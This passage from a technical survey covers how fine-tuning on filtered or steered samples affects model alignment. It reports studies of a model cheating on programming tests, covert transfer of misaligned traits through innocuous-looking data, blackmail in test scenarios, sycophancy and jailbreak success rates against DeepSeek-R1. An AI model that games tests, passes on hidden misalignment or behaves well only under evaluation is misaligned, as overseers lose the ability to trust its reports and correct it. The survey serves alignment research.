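Kutasov and colleagues attribute the difference between 15% and 3% to the reasoning in the answers. With the instruction, the model was more likely to explain which obligations it had and why they ruled out the unethical option, which it otherwise often passed over with little comment. The number of examples doesn't explain the difference, because the results were similar when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set. Their explanation is plausible, but the instruction could also have changed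 other features of the answers.

The formula for filtering suggests why the first attempt achieved so little. If the model already behaved well in 78% of the training scenarios, the filtered distribution had a KL divergence of only $\log(1/0.78)$, or 0.25, from the original. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so most of each one was text that the model would have written anyway. An added instruction $I$ changes the distribution before the filter acts on it:

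$$q_I(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, I)\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes}]}{Z_I(x)}$$

Here $Z_I(x)$ is the pass rate with the instruction. Training moves $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the model's distribution without the instruction, toward $q_I$. Passing answers that were rare under $p(y \mid x)$ can be common under $p(y \mid x, I)$, and a filter alone cannot achieve this.

In the advice dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so the model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Training on three million tokens of this data worked as well on the test scenarios as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled those scenarios.

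The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior in separate automated audits. Training on scenarios like the test reduced misalignment on the test but not in these held-out audits. Anthropic had used the test-like scenarios in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who filters for good behavior on the test scenarios can therefore remove the misbehavior that the test detects while leaving most of the misalignment in place.

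### Honest code that increased cheating

An added instruction can do harm in the same way. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025), GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems with several test cases, one of them wrong. To pass every test, the model had to cheat by writing code that returned the wrong value for that input.

While sampling, the experimenters told the model to make sure it passed the tests, even if that meant cheating, and it cheated 28% of the time. They drew ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used a judge model to remove any remaining cheats. They checked many of the answers by hand and found two or three cheats the judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers.

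They then deleted the encouragement to cheat from the prompts and trained the model on these answers. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before training. When they left the encouragement in, the same procedure made cheating less common.

The filter checked only the code, but half of the answers mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. With the encouragement removed from the prompt, the model was learning to reason about the tests unprompted, and it sometimes acted on that reasoning.

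Results from other models support this explanation. Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers increased cheating in GPT-4o and reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. But every model cheated more after this training than after training with the encouragement still in the prompt. The experimenters did not train a model on the code without the reasoning, which would have been the most direct test. They also think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

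### Traits that no reader can find

In that experiment, a person reading the answers could have noticed the talk of test cases. *Subliminal Learning* (2025) found that a model can also pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a trait to one model, the teacher, and had it generate data on an unrelated subject. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on that data.

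In the best-known case, the teacher was prompted to love owls and wrote only sequences of numbers. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that, after training on those numbers, the student named the owl as its favorite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before.

In the experiment closest to rejection sampling fine-tuning, Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher that had learned to write insecure code. The teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and they kept only those with a correct answer and reasoning that looked aligned. The student trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. Students trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not, so the mathematics itself did not cause the misalignment. Neither a model prompted to look for hidden traits nor inspection by hand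 reliably detected the trait in the data.

A follow-up, *Subliminal learning transmitting misalignment*, reports results for a similar filter. A misaligned version of Llama 3.1 8B paraphrased answers from an ordinary instruction dataset. A judge scored each paraphrase for alignment from 0 to 100, and the experimenters discarded everything below 78, the original study's threshold. A student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers gave misaligned responses 5.50% of the time, up from 0.32%. However, the average score after filtering was only about 80, so many paraphrases must have passed narrowly, and some may have contained slightly bad advice that a careful reader would notice.

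Transfer was reliable only when teacher and student shared a base model. Training on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o affected each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps explain this condition, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Let the teacher's parameters be $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\theta_0$ is the shared starting point and $\delta$ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs on some prompt respond to each parameter, so the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about $J\delta$. If the student starts at $\theta_0$ and takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap of this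 step with the teacher's own change is

$$\delta \cdot \big(\eta\, J^\top J\,\delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If the student and teacher have different starting points, $\delta$ is no longer small and the result doesn't apply. The argument also assumes that the student imitates all of the teacher's output, so only experiments can show whether a trait survives filtering.

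When a model trains on its own current samples, teacher and student are the same and $\delta$ is zero. The risk comes from common variants of the method, such as retraining the original model each round on samples from the latest one, which satisfies the condition exactly. If the latest model has picked up a fault, restarting from the original may not remove it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains of models trained on one another's filtered outputs and found that once a trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly.

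### What carries the trait

In the number experiments, the teacher's trait usually comes from a prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that such a prompt acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal activity. They measured the vector by comparing the teacher's activity with and without the trait in its prompt. A student trained on the teacher's numbers developed a closely aligned vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the change in the student removed more than half of the trait.

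This also helps explain which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, the student usually acquired the preference if adding the vector directly to the original model also produced it. For the four animals where the vector had no such effect, the preference did not transfer. Models represent concepts differently, so a vector from one model has less effect on another.

Blank and colleagues observed the effect only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Other researchers have argued that the effect is an artifact of this kind of training. Even if they are right, the effect would matter in practice because developers often use low-rank training.

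A student can acquire a trait without seeing the teacher's text. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students wrote their own answers and a misaligned teacher supplied only the probability of each token. The students became misaligned, and more strongly than when they trained on the teacher's answers. The data affected how much misalignment transferred, but the teacher determined which kinds of task it appeared on.

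A judge model can pass on a preference to a student model even when the student receives only a single score per answer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), student models wrote lists of invented words or numbers, a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal scored the lists, and the students trained on those scores by reinforcement learning. In 17 of 46 usable settings, students shifted detectably toward their judge's favorite animal, compared with runs whose judge preferred a different one. The shifts were small. In one typical case, the odds of naming one animal over the other differed by about 7% between the two runs. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges in a different model family.

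Kim and Choi explain the shift by a covariance, and the same reasoning applies to filters. Let $k(y)$ be the effect on some trait, anywhere in the model's behavior, of a small training step on answer $y$. Averaged over the model's own unfiltered samples at temperature 1, $k$ is zero, because training on them changes nothing on average. The expected effect of one step on the kept answers is therefore

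$$E[k \mid \text{kept}] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(k,a)}{Z}$$

This is the covariance identity with $k$ in place of a visible property of the answer. A filter can strengthen a trait that no answer displays if training on the answers it keeps pushes the model toward that trait. The formula holds only for a small first step of plain gradient descent, and $k$ is much harder to measure than politeness or length.

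Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, showed that selection alone can change a model's behavior. They fine-tuned models on lists of uniformly random numbers, with no teacher model, and changed the models' favorite animal by leaving selected numbers out of the loss. They chose which numbers to leave out by estimating each one's effect, so this preliminary result doesn't show that an ordinary filter would do the same by accident. The most effective numbers also differed between models, and even between training runs with different random seeds.

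### Steering the sampler

The instruction that helped Claude and the one that encouraged cheating both influenced the model after the developers had removed them. A developer can use this effect deliberately:

1. Write an instruction that describes the reasoning the answers should contain, not just the decision they should reach.
2. Add it to each prompt and sample candidates.
3. Apply all the usual tests to the candidates, and discard any that refer to the instruction itself.
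4. Delete the instruction and fine-tune on the original prompts with the kept answers.
5. Test the trained model without the instruction, including on situations unlike the training prompts.

ThinkSafe, mentioned earlier for its low rate of over-refusal, follows most of this procedure. Only harmful prompts get an added sentence asking for a refusal. Lee and colleagues screen the answers with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a public safety classifier, and train for three epochs on those that pass.

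The safety score below is the average of the harmful response rates on three benchmarks and the refusal rate on harmless prompts, so lower is better. The reasoning score is the average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Model | Safety score before | Safety score after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2% | 29.7% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 5.1% | 74.5% | 77.2% |
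| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 4.5% | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2% | 42.2% | 53.8% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 29.5% | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 19.1% | 67.7% | 67.6% |

Safety improved in every model, and reasoning never fell by more than about one point. The improvement was smallest in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which still complied with most harmful requests. ThinkSafe relies on the model already being able to recognize and refuse such requests, so it may not work on a model with no earlier safety training. Llama-Guard-3 both selected the training data and graded the answers on the three harmfulness benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect that classifier's biases.

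Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the added sentence. They drew five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. On Qwen3-8B, this left the safety score at 21.3%, slightly worse than before training. Part of the reason is that the rule removes almost every prompt that the model usually answers unsafely. If 95% of the model's answers to a prompt are safe, the prompt is kept 77% of the time, but if 30% are safe, it is kept only 0.2% of the time. Keeping one safe answer whenever there was at least one would have retained 83% of the prompts with the 30% rate. The comparison therefore exaggerates the benefit of steering over filtering.

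The reasoning in the refusals mattered in most of the models tested. When Lee and colleagues deleted it from the training answers, the safety score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. On Qwen3-0.6B, deleting it raised the safety score by almost three points but lowered reasoning accuracy by two.

Steering favors some acceptable answers over others, which moves the training set further from the model's own distribution. Lee and colleagues prove that the extra KL divergence for a prompt is at most $\log(1+V)$, where $V$ is the variance of the factors by which the instruction multiplies the probabilities of acceptable answers, divided by the square of their mean. If the instruction triples the probability of half of the acceptable answers and leaves the other half unchanged, $V$ is 0.25 and the bound is 0.22, so the distortion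 is modest.

Steering is also fast. ThinkSafe took about three hours on Qwen3-0.6B, including sampling, compared with 21 hours for GRPO with a safety reward. GRPO had a worse safety score (37.0%) but a slightly better reasoning score (45.7%).

Some methods go further and train with an instruction that invites bad behavior. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* samples answers under prompts that discourage misbehavior, then trains on those answers paired with prompts that permit it. This reduced sycophancy and several kinds of cheating. Kutasov and colleagues found that placing a "ruthless" instruction before well-behaved answers during training lowered misbehavior further. The safe choice is a training prompt that encourages misbehavior at least as much as the sampling prompt does, but the experiment with honest code used one that encouraged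 it less.

### Rewriting the answers

If steering doesn't produce good enough answers, a model can revise them before training. Kutasov and colleagues built their advice dataset this way. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, into sections and had Claude Sonnet 4 write a dilemma related to each one. Claude reviewed and improved the dilemma, then answered it under an added instruction to follow the constitution. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

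Skipping the revision of the dilemmas raised misbehavior from about 1% to 2%, which is within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewriting of the answers raised it to 19%, close to the untreated model's 22%. Those answers had already been through steering, so steering alone was not enough here, although it had worked well on the scenarios that resembled the test.

Both the rewriter and its rewritten answers need testing. In the UK AI Security Institute study, training faulty models on their own revised answers increased sycophancy. Even faithful rewriting can pass on one of the rewriter's traits that the original answers lacked. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026) had a model with a preference for dolphins paraphrase unrelated text. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points. The increase was still 18.1 points when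 the text expressed the opposite preference.

### Changing the source model

The content of the answers may not reveal a trait, so a developer should examine the model that wrote them. The developer should record which model and prompt produced or revised each answer, and test that model directly for misbehavior before using its output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing ways to prevent subliminal learning require knowing which trait to look for, so they can't replace these checks.

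If the source model fails, the developer can sample from an aligned version of it or from a model with a different base. Using a different base makes hidden transfer less likely but doesn't rule it out. In the paraphrasing follow-up, a misaligned Qwen model slightly increased misalignment in a Llama student, but a misaligned Llama model did not have this effect on a Qwen student.

Answers from another model can also damage the student's abilities. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B each generate steered safety data for the other. The DeepSeek model's safety score improved by 14.3 points, but Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy, even though the two models are about the same size. Before training on another model's answers, a developer can measure the student's perplexity on them, which is lower when the student predicts the text better. Qwen3-1.7B's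 perplexity was about 1.6 on ThinkSafe's data, compared with 7.4 on the STAR-1 data, which came from a much larger model.

A misaligned model may be fairly easy to repair. Askin and colleagues made models misaligned using one kind of task in one subject, such as medical advice, then fine-tuned them on aligned answers from another. Most combinations reduced misaligned responses to nearly zero, even when the new data matched neither the original task nor the original subject.

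## Leaving some objectives to later training, and checking the result

A developer can filter for the properties that a test can check reliably, then train for the other objectives by another method. This makes sense when very few candidates would pass every test, or when an objective matters mostly on prompts that the filtered set doesn't contain. The main risk is that each stage of training can undo part of what an earlier stage achieved.

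### How DeepSeek divided the work

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 in four stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on a few thousand worked examples, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It used the resulting model to generate a large dataset, which it filtered and used to fine-tune the base model again. A second round of reinforcement learning then added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

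For the filtered dataset, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt and kept only the correct ones. Where no rule could check an answer, it used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare the answer with a reference. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 or so, on subjects such as writing, factual questions and translation, came partly from the data used to train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek filtered the reasoning examples for correctness and readability, and left helpfulness and harmlessness to the last stage of training.

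In that stage, DeepSeek used two reward models. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged. This model scored only the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. DeepSeek trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled safe or unsafe. This model scored both the reasoning and the summary, since harmful content can appear in either.

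DeepSeek assigned each general prompt to either a helpfulness set or a harmlessness set and scored its responses with only the matching reward, so it never had to decide how much helpfulness makes up for a loss of harmlessness. But a dangerous response to a helpfulness prompt was not penalized for being dangerous, and a bare refusal of a harmlessness prompt could score as well as a careful explanation. The division works only if each prompt is in the right set.

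DeepSeek applied the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when trained on them for longer. It shows a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

| Benchmark | After first reinforcement learning | After filtered fine-tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
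| Codeforces rating | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The fine-tuning stage restarted from the base model, and training on the 800,000 examples alone made it slightly better than the model that had generated most of them. Most of the improvement on general requests came in the last stage. This comparison includes no safety benchmark, so it doesn't measure how much the last stage improved harmlessness.

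### How safe the final model was

DeepSeek tested the final model on 1,120 questions covering 28 kinds of risk, half in Chinese and half in English. GPT-4o labeled each reply as unsafe, a refusal, or safe, where safe meant a relevant answer that acknowledged the risk. In a sample, its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's safety training.

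The table also shows results with DeepSeek's external risk control, which searches each user's message for keywords and has DeepSeek-V3 review the conversations it flags. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| | Unsafe | Refused | Safe and relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 8.1% | 74.3% |
| R1 | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| R1 with risk control | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
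| R1, jailbreaks | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| R1 with risk control, jailbreaks | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

Even with the safety reward, R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model. The gap was much wider under jailbreaks, where DeepSeek-V3 gave unsafe replies 36.4% of the time. The risk control removed two thirds of the unsafe replies to ordinary questions by refusing more, but the share of safe, relevant answers fell by five points. People who run R1 themselves don't get the risk control unless they build their own.

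Scoring the reasoning for harmlessness didn't make it as safe as the final answers. On HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, R1 without risk control scored 58.0 with its reasoning hidden and 35.0 with it shown, where higher is safer. DeepSeek attributes R1's low scores on this benchmark largely to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics, so they are weaker evidence about physical danger.

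### Keeping what earlier stages taught

*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent pipeline that keeps the same order. Supervised fine-tuning is followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, then by reinforcement learning for human preferences and safety, which also has to preserve reasoning performance. Llama 2, by contrast, used rejection sampling with helpfulness and safety reward models first and added PPO only at the end.

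The order matters because the last objective has an advantage. In the reward-consistency experiments, helpfulness training cut the share of a model's answers that were harmless to 56.5%. In a later version of that study, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) also mixed the earlier harmlessness data into the helpfulness stage. The harmless share then fell only to 76.5%, but the helpfulness win rate was 63.7% instead of 72.3%. DeepSeek's final stage also combined reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

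Whether the filtering stage is worth keeping depends on the model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a pipeline of supervised training, rejection sampling fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. Skipping rejection sampling lowered an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 42.8% to 37.1%. A 27-billion-parameter model lost only 0.8 points, but the two later stages together had added only 0.6.

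### What each method learns from

Filtering, preference pairs and reinforcement learning can all start from the same candidates and scores. To a first approximation, each changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_i a_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $a_i$ is the weight on candidate $y_i$. A positive weight makes the candidate more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Suppose four candidates have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1.

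| Reward | Best-of-4 | Keep 0.5 and above | Best and worst as a pair | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | +c | +0.97 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −c | −1.10 |

GRPO's weight is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The number c in direct preference optimization is positive and shrinks as the model comes to favor the better answer.

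Under best-of-4, the model never trains on the worst candidate, so the result is the same whether that candidate is merely vague or names a lethal dose. A preference pair pushes the model away from that answer, but the push is the same whether the two rewards differ by 0.8 or by 0.1. Only GRPO's weights reflect the gaps between the candidates' rewards, and they reflect only the relative sizes of those gaps, so shrinking every gap in the group tenfold would leave the weights unchanged.

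Learning from bad answers is particularly useful for harmlessness, where the developer often knows what the model shouldn't write. It also depends more on accurate scores, because it makes a good answer with a mistakenly low score less probable instead of just leaving it out.

### Preference pairs with two objectives

Ordinary direct preference optimization needs one winner per pair, which is awkward when one answer is more helpful and the other is safer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, handle this with a method called MODPO. It takes pairs that people have compared on one objective, say helpfulness, and uses a reward model for the other. Let $y^+$ be the more helpful answer, $y^-$ the less helpful one, $w$ the weight on helpfulness, and $\Delta$ the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$. The loss is

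$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{w}\Big[\beta\Delta - (1-w)\big(r_{\text{harm}}(y^+) - r_{\text{harm}}(y^-)\big)\Big]\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. If helpfulness comparisons follow the usual preference formula, then with unlimited data the loss is lowest when

$$\beta\Delta = w\big(r_{\text{help}}(y^+) - r_{\text{help}}(y^-)\big) + (1-w)\big(r_{\text{harm}}(y^+) - r_{\text{harm}}(y^-)\big)$$

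Suppose the weights are equal and the more helpful answer leads by two points on helpfulness but trails by four on harmlessness. The right-hand side is then 1 − 2 = −1, so the model should learn to lower the relative probability of the more helpful answer. Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum has the same solution. Zhou and colleagues report equal or better results with a third of the computation, although each set of weights still needs its own model.

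Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, use simple safe/unsafe labels instead of a second reward model. Their method, BFPO, ranks helpful safe answers first, followed by unhelpful safe ones, unhelpful unsafe ones and finally helpful unsafe ones. It gives each pair a target for $\Delta$ and penalizes the squared distance from it. Up to a scaling factor, the target is

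$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,s(y^+) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,s(y^-) - \alpha$$

where $s$ is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the target is 1 if only the more helpful answer is safe and 0.5 if both are. It is −0.5 if neither is safe and −1 if only the less helpful one is. When both answers to the dog question recommend a sedative, BFPO therefore favors the one with the less usable instructions.

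Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of training the Mistral model. Higher scores are better in every column, and the last column averages the middle one with results from a second set of safety tests.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness of written replies | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization, helpfulness data only | 10.99 | 62.94 | 60.99 |
| The same, safety data only | 4.34 | 96.91 | 76.66 |
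| The same, both datasets | 14.71 | 39.71 | 49.03 |
| IPO | 13.15 | 89.76 | 74.09 |
| BFPO | 13.33 | 95.24 | 77.16 |

Pooling the two datasets produced a model that was both the most helpful and by far the most harmful. BFPO scored 1.4 points lower on helpfulness, and its replies were nearly as harmless as those of the model trained on safety data alone. But IPO, an earlier method that also uses a squared loss but lacks BFPO's safety-dependent targets, came close to BFPO on both measures. The squared loss may therefore account for much of BFPO's advantage over direct preference optimization.

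MODPO and BFPO can learn from existing preference pairs. MO-ODPO, which Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) present in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, has the model generate new pairs throughout training. At each step, the method draws random weights for the objectives, writes them into the prompt and samples two answers. The answer with the higher weighted sum of rewards becomes the preferred one. As in Rewards-in-Context, a single model can then handle many trade-offs between objectives, but with MO-ODPO it also learns from the rejected answer.

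On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, MO-ODPO achieved better combinations of the two rewards than Rewards-in-Context, which was competitive but stopped improving with further training. A separate judge model also preferred MO-ODPO's answers. This is some evidence that training on losing answers helps, although the methods also differ in what they put in the prompt and how often they sample.

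### How close filtering comes to reinforcement learning

On mathematics, filtering gets most of the benefit of reinforcement learning, as the earlier comparison of RAFT with GRPO on a Qwen model showed. Xiong and colleagues also tested a three-billion-parameter Llama model, and its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 25.9% with RAFT and to 28.4% with GRPO. Adding the two corrections borrowed from reinforcement learning brought RAFT to 27.6%. On the Qwen model, repeated rounds of direct preference optimization, which also trains on rejected answers, reached 48.8%, compared with 52.3% for plain filtering, so using those answers doesn't guarantee a better result.

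Xiong and colleagues also found that most of GRPO's advantage over a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm came from ignoring prompts on which every answer was wrong. GRPO does this automatically, because equal rewards give every answer a weight of zero. A correctness filter also ignores these prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation made little difference.

The source of the samples can matter more than the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 examples from R1's training. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved 47.0% of AIME 2024 problems, and the fine-tuned model solved 72.6%. This mainly shows the value of a stronger teacher, since the fine-tuned model learned from answers it couldn't have written itself.

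All of these scores measure the skill being trained. Chen and colleagues found that two methods that do about equally well on that skill can differ greatly in how much they damage other skills.

### When adding rewards erases a difference

With several rewards, GRPO usually adds them up and then normalizes the total within each group of answers. Liu and colleagues, whose GDPO method normalizes each reward separately, show that normalizing the total can erase differences in how well answers did. Suppose a model writes two answers to a prompt, and two tests each award 0 or 1. If the worse answer fails both tests, the better answer gets the same normalized score whether it passes one test or both.

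| | Totals | Weights in GRPO | Weights in GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer passes one test | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| Better answer passes both tests | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

In the second case the gap between the totals is twice as large, but so is the standard deviation, and dividing by it cancels the difference. GRPO therefore rewards passing one test as strongly as passing both. GDPO gives twice the weight to the answer that passes both. A final normalization across the batch keeps the weights from growing as the developer adds rewards. Best-of-2 also treats the two cases alike, since it keeps the better answer either way. Requiring candidates to pass both tests would separate the two cases.

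Compared with GRPO, GDPO raised accuracy on competition mathematics with a length limit by up to 6.3 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3 points for a four-billion-parameter one. Skipping the division by the standard deviation also separates the two cases above, but the model trained that way in a tool-use experiment failed to learn the required format.

GDPO can't favor any answer when the objectives cancel out. Suppose two of three answers pass only the helpfulness test and the third passes only the harmlessness test. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three a weight of zero. With equal weights on the objectives, the two normalized rewards for each answer are opposites, so GDPO's sum is also zero, although Liu and colleagues offer this pattern as one that GDPO can distinguish. The developer therefore has to decide which objective matters more.

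One option is to make one reward conditional on another. Liu and colleagues count an easy reward only if the answer reaches a threshold on a harder one, which worked better than giving the harder reward a larger weight. For an assistant, an answer could receive no reward for helpfulness unless it is safe enough, much like a filter with a minimum for harmlessness.

### Checking the trained model

Whatever combination of methods a developer uses, they should test the model after every stage, because the scores of the training answers don't show how the trained model behaves and a later stage can undo an earlier one. They should score each objective separately, on prompts that were in none of the training sets, since an average can hide a loss on one objective behind a gain on another. The number of prompts limits how small a loss the test can detect. With 300 prompts, a measured rate of 10%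 has a margin of error of about ±3.4 percentage points.

Harmlessness should be measured with two scores, one for compliance with harmful requests and one for refusals of harmless requests, including some that sound alarming. The second score shows when a model has become safer only by refusing more often. DeepSeek's refusal rates don't measure this, because every question in that test was about a risky subject.

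To separate the filter's effect from that of training on generated text, the developer also needs the control described earlier, a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen candidates with the same prompts and settings. The results below are invented.

| | Original model | Trained on random samples | Trained on filtered samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 61% | 70% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | 10% | 16% | 12% |
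| Refusals of harmless requests | 3% | 3% | 9% |

The filtered model complies with slightly more harmful requests than the original model because training on generated text raised compliance by six points and the filter lowered it by only four. Without the middle column, the filter would appear to have made the model less safe. A stricter filter would be a poor remedy, because the filter caused all of the increase in refusals. Changing the training settings or adding examples from another source would be better. If many prompts had no passing candidate, a further control that uses random answers to all the original prompts would show the effect of losing those prompts.

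The judge for these tests shouldn't be the scorer that selected the training answers, because the trained model may have learned features that scorer overrates. If the model improves by 10 points according to that scorer and by 3 according to an outside judge, much of the apparent gain probably comes from those features. People should also grade a sample, in case the two judges share a bias. DeepSeek used GPT-4 Turbo to compare R1's replies with other models' and showed it only the final summaries, to limit the effect of length.

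The last check is to audit the model in situations unlike its training prompts, because it may behave well only when a request is of a familiar kind. R1's unsafe replies to jailbreaks are one example. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found that 15 models on average responded safely to at least 95% of openly harmful requests, but to only 40% to 60% when they had to infer the same aim from scattered fragments. Such audits also exposed the misbehavior that remained after Anthropic trained Claude on scenarios resembling its main test. An audit no longer counts as unfamiliar once a developer has used it to choose between filters or training runs, so the developer should hold back some scenarios until the final model is ready.
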